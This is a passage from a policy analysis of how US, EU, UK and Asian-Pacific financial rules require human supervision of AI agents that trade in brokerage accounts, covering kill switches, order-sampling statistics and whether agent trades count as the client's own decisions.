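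Rule 3110 also requires firms to have a process for detecting insider trading and manipulation, and to promptly investigate any suspicious trade internally. This requirement covers the accounts of the firm, its associated persons and certain relatives. It would apply to an employee who connects an agent to a personal account at the firm. It doesn't cover ordinary clients, so for them the broker has to rely on its general transaction review and on the surveillance that other rules require, including the Market Access Rule.

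FINRA's *3120. Supervisory Control System* requires one or more principals to test the firm's supervisory procedures, amend them where the tests show a need, and report to senior management at least once a year. Firms with gross revenue of $200 million or more must include extra material in the report, such as a discussion of their compliance work on trading. A broker that accepts agents could usefully test its procedures by sending harmless but suspicious-looking orders through a test account and checking whether the alert reaches the person named in the procedures.

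FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, published in March 2015, gives more specific advice on automated trading in five areas: general risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. It encourages firms to track changes to their code and to keep a plain summary of each algorithm, so that supervisors can understand its purpose without reading the code. In January 2017, FINRA began requiring the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as securities traders.

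Both measures assume that someone at the firm designed the strategy. A supervisor can check a rule-based algorithm against a summary such as "splits large orders into pieces of no more than 500 shares". But the supervisor could predict very little about what a language model will buy from a summary such as "buys companies with improving prospects". If the client wrote the mandate and another company built the model, the broker may not even have a summary.

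### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA's position became more specific over the following year, but it issued no new rules. Its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* chapter warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the user's authority, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result.

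The chapter then suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use at any time.

FINRA said only that firms "may wish to consider" these measures, but DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, some adapted form of quality-control testing, or both. That reading seems sensible, because Rule 3110 already requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, and a firm with no human checks and no testing would struggle to show that it had one.

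The next step came on 27 January 2026, a date Orrick (2026) gives. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, described what FINRA had learned from talking to numerous brokers about their own agents. Ruppert, who is FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed six types:

- conversational agents
- software development agents
- fraud detection agents
- agents that watch for market abuse and money laundering
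- agents that automate business processes
- agents that execute trades

Ruppert stated that the post created no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the suggested safeguards for AI agents include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

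Almazora doesn't specify whether the advice to keep agents out of trading systems covers agents that clients connect. It would be strange if it did, because many of those agents are meant for trading. FINRA's earlier texts also suggest a narrower scope. The 2026 report addresses firms "exploring and developing AI agents", and Ruppert's observations concern member firms' own use. The 2027 safeguards, too, are probably mainly for agents that firms use themselves, but this remains unclear.

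Robinhood's built-in agents are harder to classify. The customer decides what the agent should do, but Robinhood chose the models, built the service and runs it. The 2026 report advises firms to match supervision to the agent "being implemented", and Robinhood is plainly implementing these agents. If the 2027 safeguards apply to them, Robinhood can't follow the suggestion about trading systems with this product, so it would need to show that its other controls make up for that. The suggestion isn't a ban, and in January FINRA had listed trade execution among the uses firms were exploring.

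### What SEC examiners look for

The SEC also examines brokers, and it inspects FINRA's own work. On 23 October 2026, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the fiscal year that had begun on 1 October. They include brokers' trading practices and supervision, and emerging technologies such as "super intelligence", the government's new name for ordinary AI. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) traces the name to an executive order of 29 September. The SEC's announcement doesn't mention agents that clients connect to their accounts.

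Examiners' emphasis has changed since the previous year. The 2026 priorities called for reviews of automated investment tools, AI and trading algorithms (Orrick, 2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, cited by Hunter, examiners were then mainly interested in what firms claimed about their AI, and now give more weight to firms' protection against AI-enabled threats such as cloned voices. A broker that is well prepared for these threats could still supervise AI agents' orders poorly.

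Examiners may still find that weakness by asking an ordinary question about supervision. *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the SEC has been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use technology and AI. Many firms may not have a good answer, since *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) found in August that few had clear policies on human oversight, even though they were using AI more than ever.

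The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations. Hunter notes that the tools are meant to supplement examiners' judgement without replacing it, much the same standard FINRA suggests for brokers. With better tools, examiners could check a broker's records of agent trading in bulk and find problems that the broker's own reviewers missed.

### Where staff approve an agent's work

The staff review arrangements described in most detail so far involve office work. On 28 January 2026, InvestmentNews' *Raymond James unveils proprietary AI operations agent* covered the launch of Rai, an agent the US brokerage group built for its operations staff. Employees ask it questions in a chat window, and it draws on the firm's systems and policy documents to help them decide what to do. Raymond James promised "full human-in-the-loop oversight" of how staff use Rai's recommendations.

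Rai is a launched product, but it advises on operations and doesn't draft orders for a trading desk. An employee who gets a wrong answer about a policy can often correct the mistake later, but a trader who approves a wrong order may have only seconds to correct it.

There is less evidence that trade execution agents are in use. Ruppert lists them among the types of agent that brokers are "beginning to explore", with "varying levels of human oversight". That phrase could mean that a trader approves every order, watches a screen or only sets limits, and Ruppert names no firms. The post is evidence of interest in these agents, but it doesn't show that staff at any particular desk approve AI-drafted orders or how many bad ones they catch. FINRA's 2026 report found that the most common use of generative AI among its members was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

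A desk that did use such an agent would have one advantage over a retail client, because two people would have a chance to notice a problem. The trader approves the trade beforehand, and a principal, who can't be the same person, reviews the trader's work afterwards. Their checks aren't fully independent, though. If both rely on the agent's summary of the order, both may miss the same error, and a principal who knows that an experienced trader approved the order may look less closely.

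Firms also have to decide where in the process a person should check the AI's work. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (October 2025) warned that a chain of AI tasks can carry more risk than the sum of its steps. Suppose an agent reads the news, picks a share, calculates a position size, chooses a price and writes the order, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 9.6% of its orders will contain at least one, slightly less than the 10% total of the five 2% risks. The combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms only when one error makes another worse, for instance when the agent picks the wrong company and buys ten times too many of its shares. A trader who checks the share and the position size before the agent chooses a price could catch both errors.

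In June 2020, FINRA described firms that had separate validation teams test their AI models, sometimes by removing one piece of data to see whether the output changed. If a model is supposed to rely on company earnings but gives the same answer without them, something is wrong. A model owner could test a trading agent the same way, by giving it the same request with and without the latest earnings report. Each version would need to be run many times because a language model's output varies randomly.

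### Reviewing a sample of orders

Suppose clients' agents send a broker 10,000 orders in a day. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, which is an eight-hour day's work for about 42 people. A principal could instead have staff check 300 orders chosen at random, which would take ten hours.

If a fraction p of all orders are bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the firm finds no errors in a sample of 300 orders, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. There could still be up to about 100 bad orders among the 10,000.

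This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad order in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles.

| Errors found in 300 orders | Upper limit on bad orders in 10,000, if the reviewer catches every error | Upper limit if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 160 | 310 |
| 3 | 260 | 510 |

Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers planted. If a firm's reviewers caught bad orders at that rate, finding none in a sample would be consistent with about 730 bad orders. A firm that reports sampling results should therefore also measure how often its reviewers catch bad orders, for example by mixing in orders it knows to be wrong.

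The reviewer also needs to know what the client asked for. Robinhood's support staff can see both the request and what the agent did, but a broker that receives only the order from an outside AI application can't compare the two. That broker can find oversized positions or signs of manipulation in its sample, but it can't measure how often agents misunderstand their clients.

Random sampling is also poor at finding rare, disastrous orders. Suppose five of the 10,000 orders each put a client's entire account into options that expire on Friday. A random sample of 300 has a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Software can list every order worth more than half of an account, and a person can then read them all.

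Clustered errors are another reason to target the review. Suppose an AI company updates its model at noon, and the new version places 400 orders that afternoon, 40 of them bad. The random sample would include about 12 of those orders and have a 30% chance of missing all the bad ones. If staff checked 50 orders from the new version alone, which takes less than two hours, they would almost certainly find at least one bad order.

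Targeted review can't replace the random sample, however, because it reveals little about the orders nobody thought to target. A principal who reads the 100 largest orders every day won't notice that an agent keeps buying the wrong share in $50 amounts. Random selection gives every order the same chance of being read, so it can find problems the firm didn't know to look for, which targeted review can then cover.

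### Whether staff can keep up with agents

Critics of human supervision can point out that agents trade faster than people read. A principal who reviews a trade in the evening can't prevent the loss. Even Knight Capital's staff, who were watching the firm's positions grow, took 45 minutes to stop its order router.

The usual answer is that staff don't need to monitor individual orders. They can set limits in advance, investigate the exceptions that software flags, and approve changes to the system. Knight's losses support this answer as much as the objection. Nobody could have reviewed its 4 million trades, but a second check of the update or an enforced account limit could have prevented most of the damage.

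Limits work equally well for agents and older algorithms, because a $2,000 daily cap works without anyone predicting what the agent will buy. Exceptions are harder to supervise because someone has to review each one. If software flags 1% of 10,000 daily orders and each takes five minutes to review, one person can just about finish them in a working day. At 5%, the firm needs more than five people, and if most of the flags are false alarms, those people may start closing them without much thought. A firm that can't hire more reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging an order, so which orders get reviewed depends partly on its staffing budget.

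Software can help staff work through the queue of alerts, and FINRA lists surveillance agents among the tools that brokers are exploring. A firm that lets an agent close alerts has to supervise the agent too. If staff recheck 300 randomly chosen alerts that the agent closed and find no mistakes, up to about 1% of its closures could still be wrong. FINRA's 2026 report says that if firms rely on generative AI for supervision, their procedures may need to address the model's accuracy and reliability.

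Staff supervision is weakest over changes to the trading system. A firm that approves every edit to a rule-based program has reviewed everything that could alter its behaviour. But a client's agent may behave differently after the AI company updates the model or the client rewords the mandate, and the broker's staff approve neither change. Ruppert acknowledges that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

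A broker could recover some control by requiring AI applications to report their model version with each order. It could then treat a new version much like new code, with lower limits until staff have checked, say, its first 300 orders. This would slow down clients who want the latest model and wouldn't catch changes in how a client words its instructions, but it would keep a bad update from trading at full size in every account.

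Someone has to be able to act on what the checks find. If an update makes thousands of agents misbehave, the first employee to notice may be a junior analyst on the surveillance team. The written procedures should name who can shut off the AI application immediately and who takes over when that person is unavailable.

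## Human oversight rules in Europe, Asia and Australia

In the EU, a firm's duties depend partly on how much of an order a computer decides. The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the EU's main law on investment services, places extra duties on firms that engage in algorithmic trading.

*Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out the definition of algorithmic trading. A computer algorithm must automatically determine, with "limited or no human intervention", individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades don't count.

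### Orders a client approves and orders an agent places alone

In response to the earlier request to trim a holding to 10% of the account, the agent drafts a sale of 40 shares at a limit of $200, and the client reads and submits it. Since the client could have changed or refused the order, a broker might argue that the human intervention was more than "limited".

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, rejects that argument. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA concludes that an algorithm has still determined an order's parameters even if a trader must authorise each order before it goes to a venue. On ESMA's reading, an order falls outside the definition only if a person determines all of its parameters. A client who cut the quantity from 40 shares to 35 but kept the agent's price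 would still be submitting an algorithmic order.

ESMA's example involves a professional trader, but the same reasoning applies to a client trading on a phone. An order that an agent places on its own is an easier case, because the agent also decides when to trade and nobody sees the order before it goes out.

Read-only access mostly falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA doesn't count an algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. This clearly covers a client who reads an AI's analysis and then works out their own order. It less clearly covers a client who copies "40 shares" from the chat into an order ticket.

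A more detailed EU rule, whose UK version appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, supports ESMA. It treats human intervention as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. But it describes the system as deciding "according to pre-determined parameters", which fits a language model poorly. An agent told to hold the "top 10 AI-theme stocks", for example, has very few parameters fixed in advance. A broker could argue from that wording that its agent falls outside the rules, although it would be strange if the least predictable systems faced the fewest duties. ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading also include strategies driven by machine learning.

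ESMA's reading makes sense in terms of risk, because a client who approves a mistaken draft without noticing the error sends the same bad order to market as an agent acting alone. The drawback is that the definition then covers almost all trading. ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception.

### Who is responsible for a client's agent

These duties apply to investment firms, so a private client who connects Claude to an account doesn't have to comply with them. It is less clear whether the broker has to comply because of that client's agent.

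When a firm buys or outsources an algorithm, ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. The firm must understand the algorithm's design, testing and operation well enough to control it, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. This would apply to an EU broker that built an agent into its app using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

An outside agent better fits another arrangement in the briefing, in which one party's algorithm generates an order and another party executes it. ESMA considers both parties to be engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. If this applied to a client's agent, the broker would be responsible for testing and monitoring a model it didn't choose. But ESMA's example involves two firms, so a broker could argue that the arrangement was never meant to cover retail clients.

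ESMA lets a firm meet some technical requirements by having the supplier promise in a contract that its system complies. A broker that accepts nearly any AI application may have no such contract with most of the suppliers. If national regulators apply the strict reading, brokers will have a reason to offer a short list of approved models, as Robinhood does with its built-in agents in the US.

EU law also regulates direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders straight to a venue using the firm's trading code. The firm must make sure the client complies, and bears sole responsibility if the client isn't an investment firm. Ordinary online brokerage generally falls outside this category because the client can't control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. Connecting an AI agent through MCP wouldn't normally change that.

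A broker that proved its clients' agents weren't doing algorithmic trading would mainly avoid the formal testing, monitoring and self-assessment. ESMA still expects such firms to have controls against mistaken orders, including price collars, maximum order values and checks that the client has the cash or shares. It also suggests warnings about old data feeds, which might have helped at Citigroup.

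### The people RTS 6 requires

Those formal duties are in regulatory technical standard 6 (RTS 6), originally adopted as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016. RTS 6 doesn't require a person to approve each order, but it gives people specific jobs before, during and after trading.

Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch or substantial update of an algorithm before it happens. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of products and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. It must record who made each material change and who approved it.

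According to the regulation's introduction, a firm doesn't have to test an algorithm that only makes investment decisions if people execute the orders by non-automated means. A client's tap on "submit" probably wouldn't count as non-automated execution, because the broker's software still sends the order to market automatically.

RTS 6 requires a firm to have enough staff who understand its systems, trading strategies and legal obligations. Risk and compliance staff must know enough to follow up alerts, and must have the authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must always be able to reach whoever controls the kill switch.

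While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm or someone in an independent risk function must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time, including its clients' trading. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight Capital's pace, a firm would make about $12 million in unwanted trades in five seconds. A retail agent that buys $500 of shares twice a minute would place at most one order in that time. In either case, the person's response takes longer than the alert, and RTS 6 requires only that staff respond "in a timely manner".

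RTS 6 separately requires a system to switch off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a broker set that number at five, the agent that buys $100 of a falling share at every check would stop after spending $500, and an employee would have a reason to look at the mandate. But RTS 6 lets the firm choose the number, and one chosen for a fast professional strategy might never stop a retail agent.

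RTS 6 requires a firm to have kill functionality that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including orders from clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the client behind each order. This kill functionality is broader than the disconnect button that some brokers give clients. In the earlier example of an agent that left $4,000 of open orders behind, staff at a firm covered by RTS 6 would have to be able to cancel those orders, but the rule doesn't require the client's own button to cancel them.

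Each year, the firm must assess its algorithms, approval procedures and compliance. The risk management function writes the assessment report, the internal audit function, if the firm has one, checks it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes testing the firm's systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If a broker's clients are rapidly adopting agents, their activity could soon exceed the tested levels.

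### What ESMA added in February 2026

ESMA (2026) published its briefing on 26 February to make national regulators' approaches more consistent. The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. Part of it came from a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares that Citigroup's mistaken orders caused.

The briefing's advice on warnings reads like a response to that incident. A "hard" block must stop an order, and ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around it by splitting the order. For "soft" blocks, ESMA recommends requiring active input, such as typing the order's details again. At Citigroup, retyping 58 million into the wrong field might have repeated the mistake, but someone asked to enter the basket's value in dollars would have had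 to think about the right number.

ESMA also wants firms to apply size limits both to an original order and to the smaller orders it is split into. This addresses the order-splitting seen in the *TradeGauntlet* experiment. It would work less well against an agent that makes ten separate decisions to buy chip shares, because there is no original order to apply the limit to.

ESMA's advice on updates is the hardest to apply to language models, because a broker that doesn't know when an AI company has updated a client's model can't retest it. RTS 6 requires new testing after a material change, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component, replace an outside provider or let an algorithm trade new products. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

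Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing rules for algorithms and models, including RTS 6, rest on three assumptions: someone has written down the logic behind each decision, the firm's own books describe the state of the system, and a tested version keeps behaving the same way until the firm replaces it. Language-model agents can violate all three. Their explanations may misstate why they acted, they can carry beliefs between sessions in their own memory, and they may give different answers to the same request.

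ESMA says a firm's compliance staff must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and regulators should check whether the firm's annual self-assessment takes account of AI. A firm can explain which data an agent received and which limits applied to it, but will find it much harder to explain why the agent chose one company over another, since the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

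### The EU AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, also has a human-oversight rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended up to 27 July 2026) requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. That is a modest aim, given how often people in the experiments described earlier approved bad requests while looking directly at them. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't require approval of each action.

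These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Council of the EU, 2026). The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

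Brokerage trading is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, though the list is reviewed annually. The financial uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* are evaluating people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A broker could still fall under the Act through a related service, such as using AI to judge whether a client is creditworthy enough for a margin loan.

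An agent that talks to clients may also have to meet the Act's transparency rules, which cover AI intended to interact directly with people. Those rules add little protection against a bad trade for a client who chose to connect ChatGPT, because that client already knows it is an AI. The most important human oversight duties for trading in the EU come from MiFID II and RTS 6.

### The United Kingdom

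The UK kept much of this framework when it left the EU. The FCA Handbook's definition of *algorithmic trading* has the same test of "limited or no human intervention", and the UK retains its own version of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). ESMA's briefing doesn't bind British firms, although Macfarlanes suggests it may help them understand similar rules. A UK broker could therefore argue more freely that a client's approval takes an order outside the definition, but it would have to overcome the words "any of the stages" in Article 18.

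In the UK, the FCA's certification rules also require firms to certify people who approve the use of a trading algorithm, approve changes to it or have significant responsibility for monitoring it. The firm must confirm at least once a year that they are fit for the job.

The FCA has so far relied on general rules for AI in retail investing. In September 2025, it said it didn't plan extra regulations for AI and pointed to existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. In January 2026, it opened a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, including AI agents that act for consumers.

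The Consumer Duty doesn't specify whether a client must approve each trade, so a broker would have to judge for itself what harm it could foresee. If its records showed that clients approved almost every draft trade within two seconds, the broker would struggle to argue that the approval step protected them. It could also breach the Duty if its approval screen were so slow or confusing that clients missed trades they wanted.

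In August 2025, the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found progress since its 2018 report, but also weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and in the technical knowledge of some compliance staff. Algorithms are these firms' main business, and they have no retail clients. A retail broker whose clients use dozens of different models is unlikely to find it easier to recruit compliance staff with enough technical knowledge.

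### India's framework for retail algorithms

India has rules specifically for retail clients who trade through algorithms. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national market regulator, issued them in a circular of 4 February 2025. They cover algorithms that connect to a broker through an API, an interface that lets other software send the broker orders. SEBI later postponed the start and required all brokers to comply by 1 April 2026.

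Under the framework, a company that supplies an algorithm through a broker's API acts on the broker's behalf, and the broker handles clients' complaints and monitors the connection for prohibited activity. The broker needs the exchange's permission before offering an algorithm to clients. Exchanges supervise the resulting trading and must be able to halt a particular algorithm with a kill switch.

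Under a lighter rule, clients who write their own algorithms have to register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if they exceed a threshold that the exchanges initially set at 10 orders per second. The faulty agent described earlier, which bought $500 of shares twice a minute, would have run at one three-hundredth of that rate. The threshold is a sensible way to identify programs that could strain an exchange, but it won't identify an agent that is slowly spending a client's savings on the wrong share.

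SEBI also divides algorithms by whether users can see how they work. A "white box" algorithm has logic that the user knows and can reproduce, such as splitting an order into ten equal parts. The provider of any other algorithm, called a "black box", must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register it again if the logic changes.

SEBI designed its black-box category for companies that sell trading strategies. A language-model agent seems to fit because its user can't inspect its logic or count on reproducing its decisions, but a company that makes a general assistant isn't selling a strategy, and a client who connects that assistant hasn't really written an algorithm. If SEBI treated each model update as a change of logic, the provider might have to register again several times a year. If it treated the agent as the client's own program,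 most retail agents would trade far too slowly to need registration.

Under SEBI's framework, the main human decisions come before orders are placed, when the exchange permits an algorithm and the broker agrees to offer it. The framework doesn't require a person to confirm each order.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

Singapore comes closest to specifying when a person should decide, though only in voluntary guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in all industries. The framework advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially if it is high-stakes or irreversible. A broker following this advice could reasonably treat market orders, which are effectively irreversible, differently from limit orders far from the current price, which are easier to undo.

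The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines for financial institutions. The proposals cover AI agents as well as older systems. They would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk, and firms would have to match their controls, including human oversight, to the harm each use could cause. A broker might therefore require human approval for options trades but let an agent rebalance a small share portfolio without it.

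In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on licensed firms' use of generative AI language models. The SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, it expects a person to check the model's output for factual accuracy before the client receives it.

Suppose a Hong Kong broker built an AI agent that sent a client the message, "Buy this company because its profits doubled." Under the circular, an employee should check the profit claim before the client reads it. This could catch an invented figure that the client wouldn't have questioned. But it would slow the conversation, and a check for factual accuracy might miss a purchase far too large for the client's account. The circular applies less clearly to a client's own Claude or ChatGPT, because the broker doesn't supply that model's output.

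The SFC's older rules on electronic trading apply to the order itself. Its Code of Conduct requires firms to be able to stop a system from sending orders and to cancel any unexecuted orders. At least one responsible officer or executive officer must oversee the system, and the people who design or use trading algorithms must have suitable qualifications. The Code isn't law, but the SFC can take a breach into account when it decides whether a firm is fit to keep its licence.

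In Australia, the rules depend on whether a person at the broker handles the order. The market integrity rules of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) apply to "automated order processing", in which an order reaches the market without one of the broker's authorised traders entering it by hand. This covers both an order that a client approves on a phone and one that an AI agent places overnight. Brokers must have automatic filters for such orders and be able to suspend a particular client's trading immediately.

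This avoids the European argument about how much intervention is "limited", but it also gives the client's approval no legal weight as a safeguard under those rules. In October 2024, ASIC published a broader review of AI use at 23 financial firms, which found that they mostly used AI to support human decisions. ASIC warned that the firms' governance could fall behind as they adopted more AI. Agents that trade alone are the kind of change it was warning about, although few retail brokers offered them then.

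### The rules compared

The table covers the main rule or guidance in each place. Dates show when a regulator issued or last changed the text.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Required human role | Responsible party | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, trading rules | An algorithm sets any order parameter, even if a person approves the order (ESMA's reading) | Authorise launches and updates, monitor in real time, control the kill switch, approve the annual assessment | The investment firm, including for algorithms it buys | RTS 6 binding; ESMA briefing advisory (February 2026) |
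| EU, AI Act | A high-risk use, which currently excludes algorithmic trading | Understand, override and stop the system | Mainly the system's provider, with a role for the firm using it | Binding; Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 |
| UK | Similar definition to the EU's, without ESMA's briefing | Similar to RTS 6, plus certified individuals | The investment firm | Binding; no separate AI rules planned (September 2025) |
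| India | An algorithm connects through a broker's API; a client's own needs registration above 10 orders per second | Exchange and broker permit the algorithm; no approval of each order | The broker | Binding (circular of February 2025; full compliance due April 2026) |
| Singapore | Use of AI agents, with stricter checks for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Approve actions at chosen checkpoints | The organisation using the agent | Voluntary (January 2026); financial guidelines proposed (November 2025) |
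| Hong Kong | A firm gives clients AI-generated recommendations, advice or research | Check factual accuracy before the client sees the output | The licensed firm | Regulatory guidance (November 2024) |
| Australia | An order reaches the market without a broker's trader entering it | Maintain filters and be able to suspend trading | The broker | Binding market integrity rules |

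## Whether the trade counts as the client's own decision

Under ESMA's reading of the algorithmic trading rules, an order can count as algorithmic whether a client approves it or an AI agent places it alone. But the client's approval can matter a great deal under investor protection law, because a broker that only carries out a client's decision owes that client much less than one that suggested or decided on the trade.

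### Self-directed, recommended and discretionary trades

In a self-directed trade, the client decides what to buy or sell and the broker carries out the order. The broker has to handle the order properly but doesn't have to judge whether the investment suits the client. If a client wants to put their whole $20,000 into one small mining company, the broker can generally accept the order.

In a recommended trade, the broker suggests the investment and the client decides. In the US, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies to the recommendation. Debevoise explains that the broker must be able to show that its suggestion was in the client's best interest, given the costs, the client's investment profile and the reasonably available alternatives. The broker must also meet duties on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

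Suppose a broker suggests a fund that charges 0.75% a year when a nearly identical one charges 0.05%. On $20,000, the difference is $140 a year, and the broker would need a good reason for suggesting the more expensive fund. If the client had picked that fund without prompting, the broker wouldn't have to justify it.

A suggestion can be a recommendation even if the broker calls it something else. US regulators ask whether the client could reasonably take it as a call to act, and how closely it fits that client's situation.

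In a discretionary trade, someone other than the client decides. When a broker or its employee has this power, FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires the client's prior written authorisation "to a stated individual or individuals", and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing, review the account often, and avoid trades that are excessive in size or frequency for the client's resources. The agent described earlier, which replaced its whole portfolio every day and lost about 40% to trading costs, might well break that last rule, but only if the rule covered the account.

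Rule 3260 makes an exception when the client has chosen the security and the amount, and leaves only the price or time to someone else. "Sell 40 of these shares when the price looks good today" fits the exception, but "Buy the top 10 AI-theme stocks" doesn't, because the client hasn't chosen the companies. This freedom normally ends with the business day, unless the client extends it in a signed and dated note.

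A separate law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, covers firms in the business of giving securities advice for pay. Registered advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The SEC charged BlueCrest Capital, for example, with failing to disclose that an algorithm was managing much of its clients' money and doing worse than the firm's human traders. A broker doesn't have to register as an adviser if its advice is solely incidental to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for the advice.

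### One purchase, four arrangements

Suppose a client connects Claude to a brokerage account, Claude suggests buying $2,000 of a chip company's shares, and the client reviews the draft and submits it. For the broker, this is a self-directed trade, because the broker didn't choose the model or write the suggestion. That could change if the broker shaped the advice, for instance if its MCP server supplied a list of "top picks" that Claude repeated to the client.

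If the client tells the same agent to find promising chip companies and buy their shares without asking, the agent has discretion in the ordinary sense of the word. Robinhood nevertheless classes its account for outside agents as self-directed and tells clients that "all investment decisions are yours". The same page describes the product as a way to automate investment decisions. When Robinhood launched the account in May 2026, it disclosed that the account "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing". The help page has almost the same sentence but omits "self-directed".

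Robinhood's label has some support in the rules. Rule 3260 restricts discretion that a firm or its registered representatives exercise, and an outside agent is neither. The closest human equivalent is a client who lets a friend trade the account. FINRA's *Rule 408T. Discretionary Power in Customers' Accounts* then requires the client's written authorisation before a firm accepts orders from "a person other than the customer", and the signature of anyone who will exercise discretion. Software can't sign a form, so a broker can argue that the agent is a tool, like a stop order, and that its orders come from the client. That argument is stronger when a precise mandate from the client leaves the agent little to decide.

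If the broker isn't the adviser, the AI company might be. It charges for a subscription, and its agent may suggest trades after reading the client's holdings. But it sells a general assistant and could deny that it is in the business of investment advice. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, consider it an open question whether an autonomous agent gives investment advice at all. They also ask whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform that deploys the agent or the firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may settle this case by case, with years of litigation. Debevoise adds that a company whose AI tool helps people place trades could also count as a broker.

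An agent supplied by the broker is harder to classify, because one conversation can produce all three kinds of trade. If a client tells a built-in Robinhood agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, the client has made the decision. If the client asks which carmaker to buy and the agent answers "Ford, because you own few industrial companies", the answer looks like a recommendation. If the client turns off Trade Approvals and tells the agent to pick a carmaker, the purchase looks discretionary.

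According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like following one from the internet or a friend. Robinhood's agreement for employees testing the built-in agent calls the agent a "first-party experience" and acknowledges that Robinhood provides the tools, skills and interface. But it attributes the agent's answers to the outside company's model and denies that they are Robinhood's recommendations. Robinhood has a similar disclaimer for its in-app assistant.

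The comparison with a friend isn't convincing, because a friend doesn't hold a brokerage licence, decide which account data to consult or charge by the token. A regulator might also see that charge as special compensation for advice under the Advisers Act. Robinhood could reply that clients pay for computing whether or not they ask for advice.
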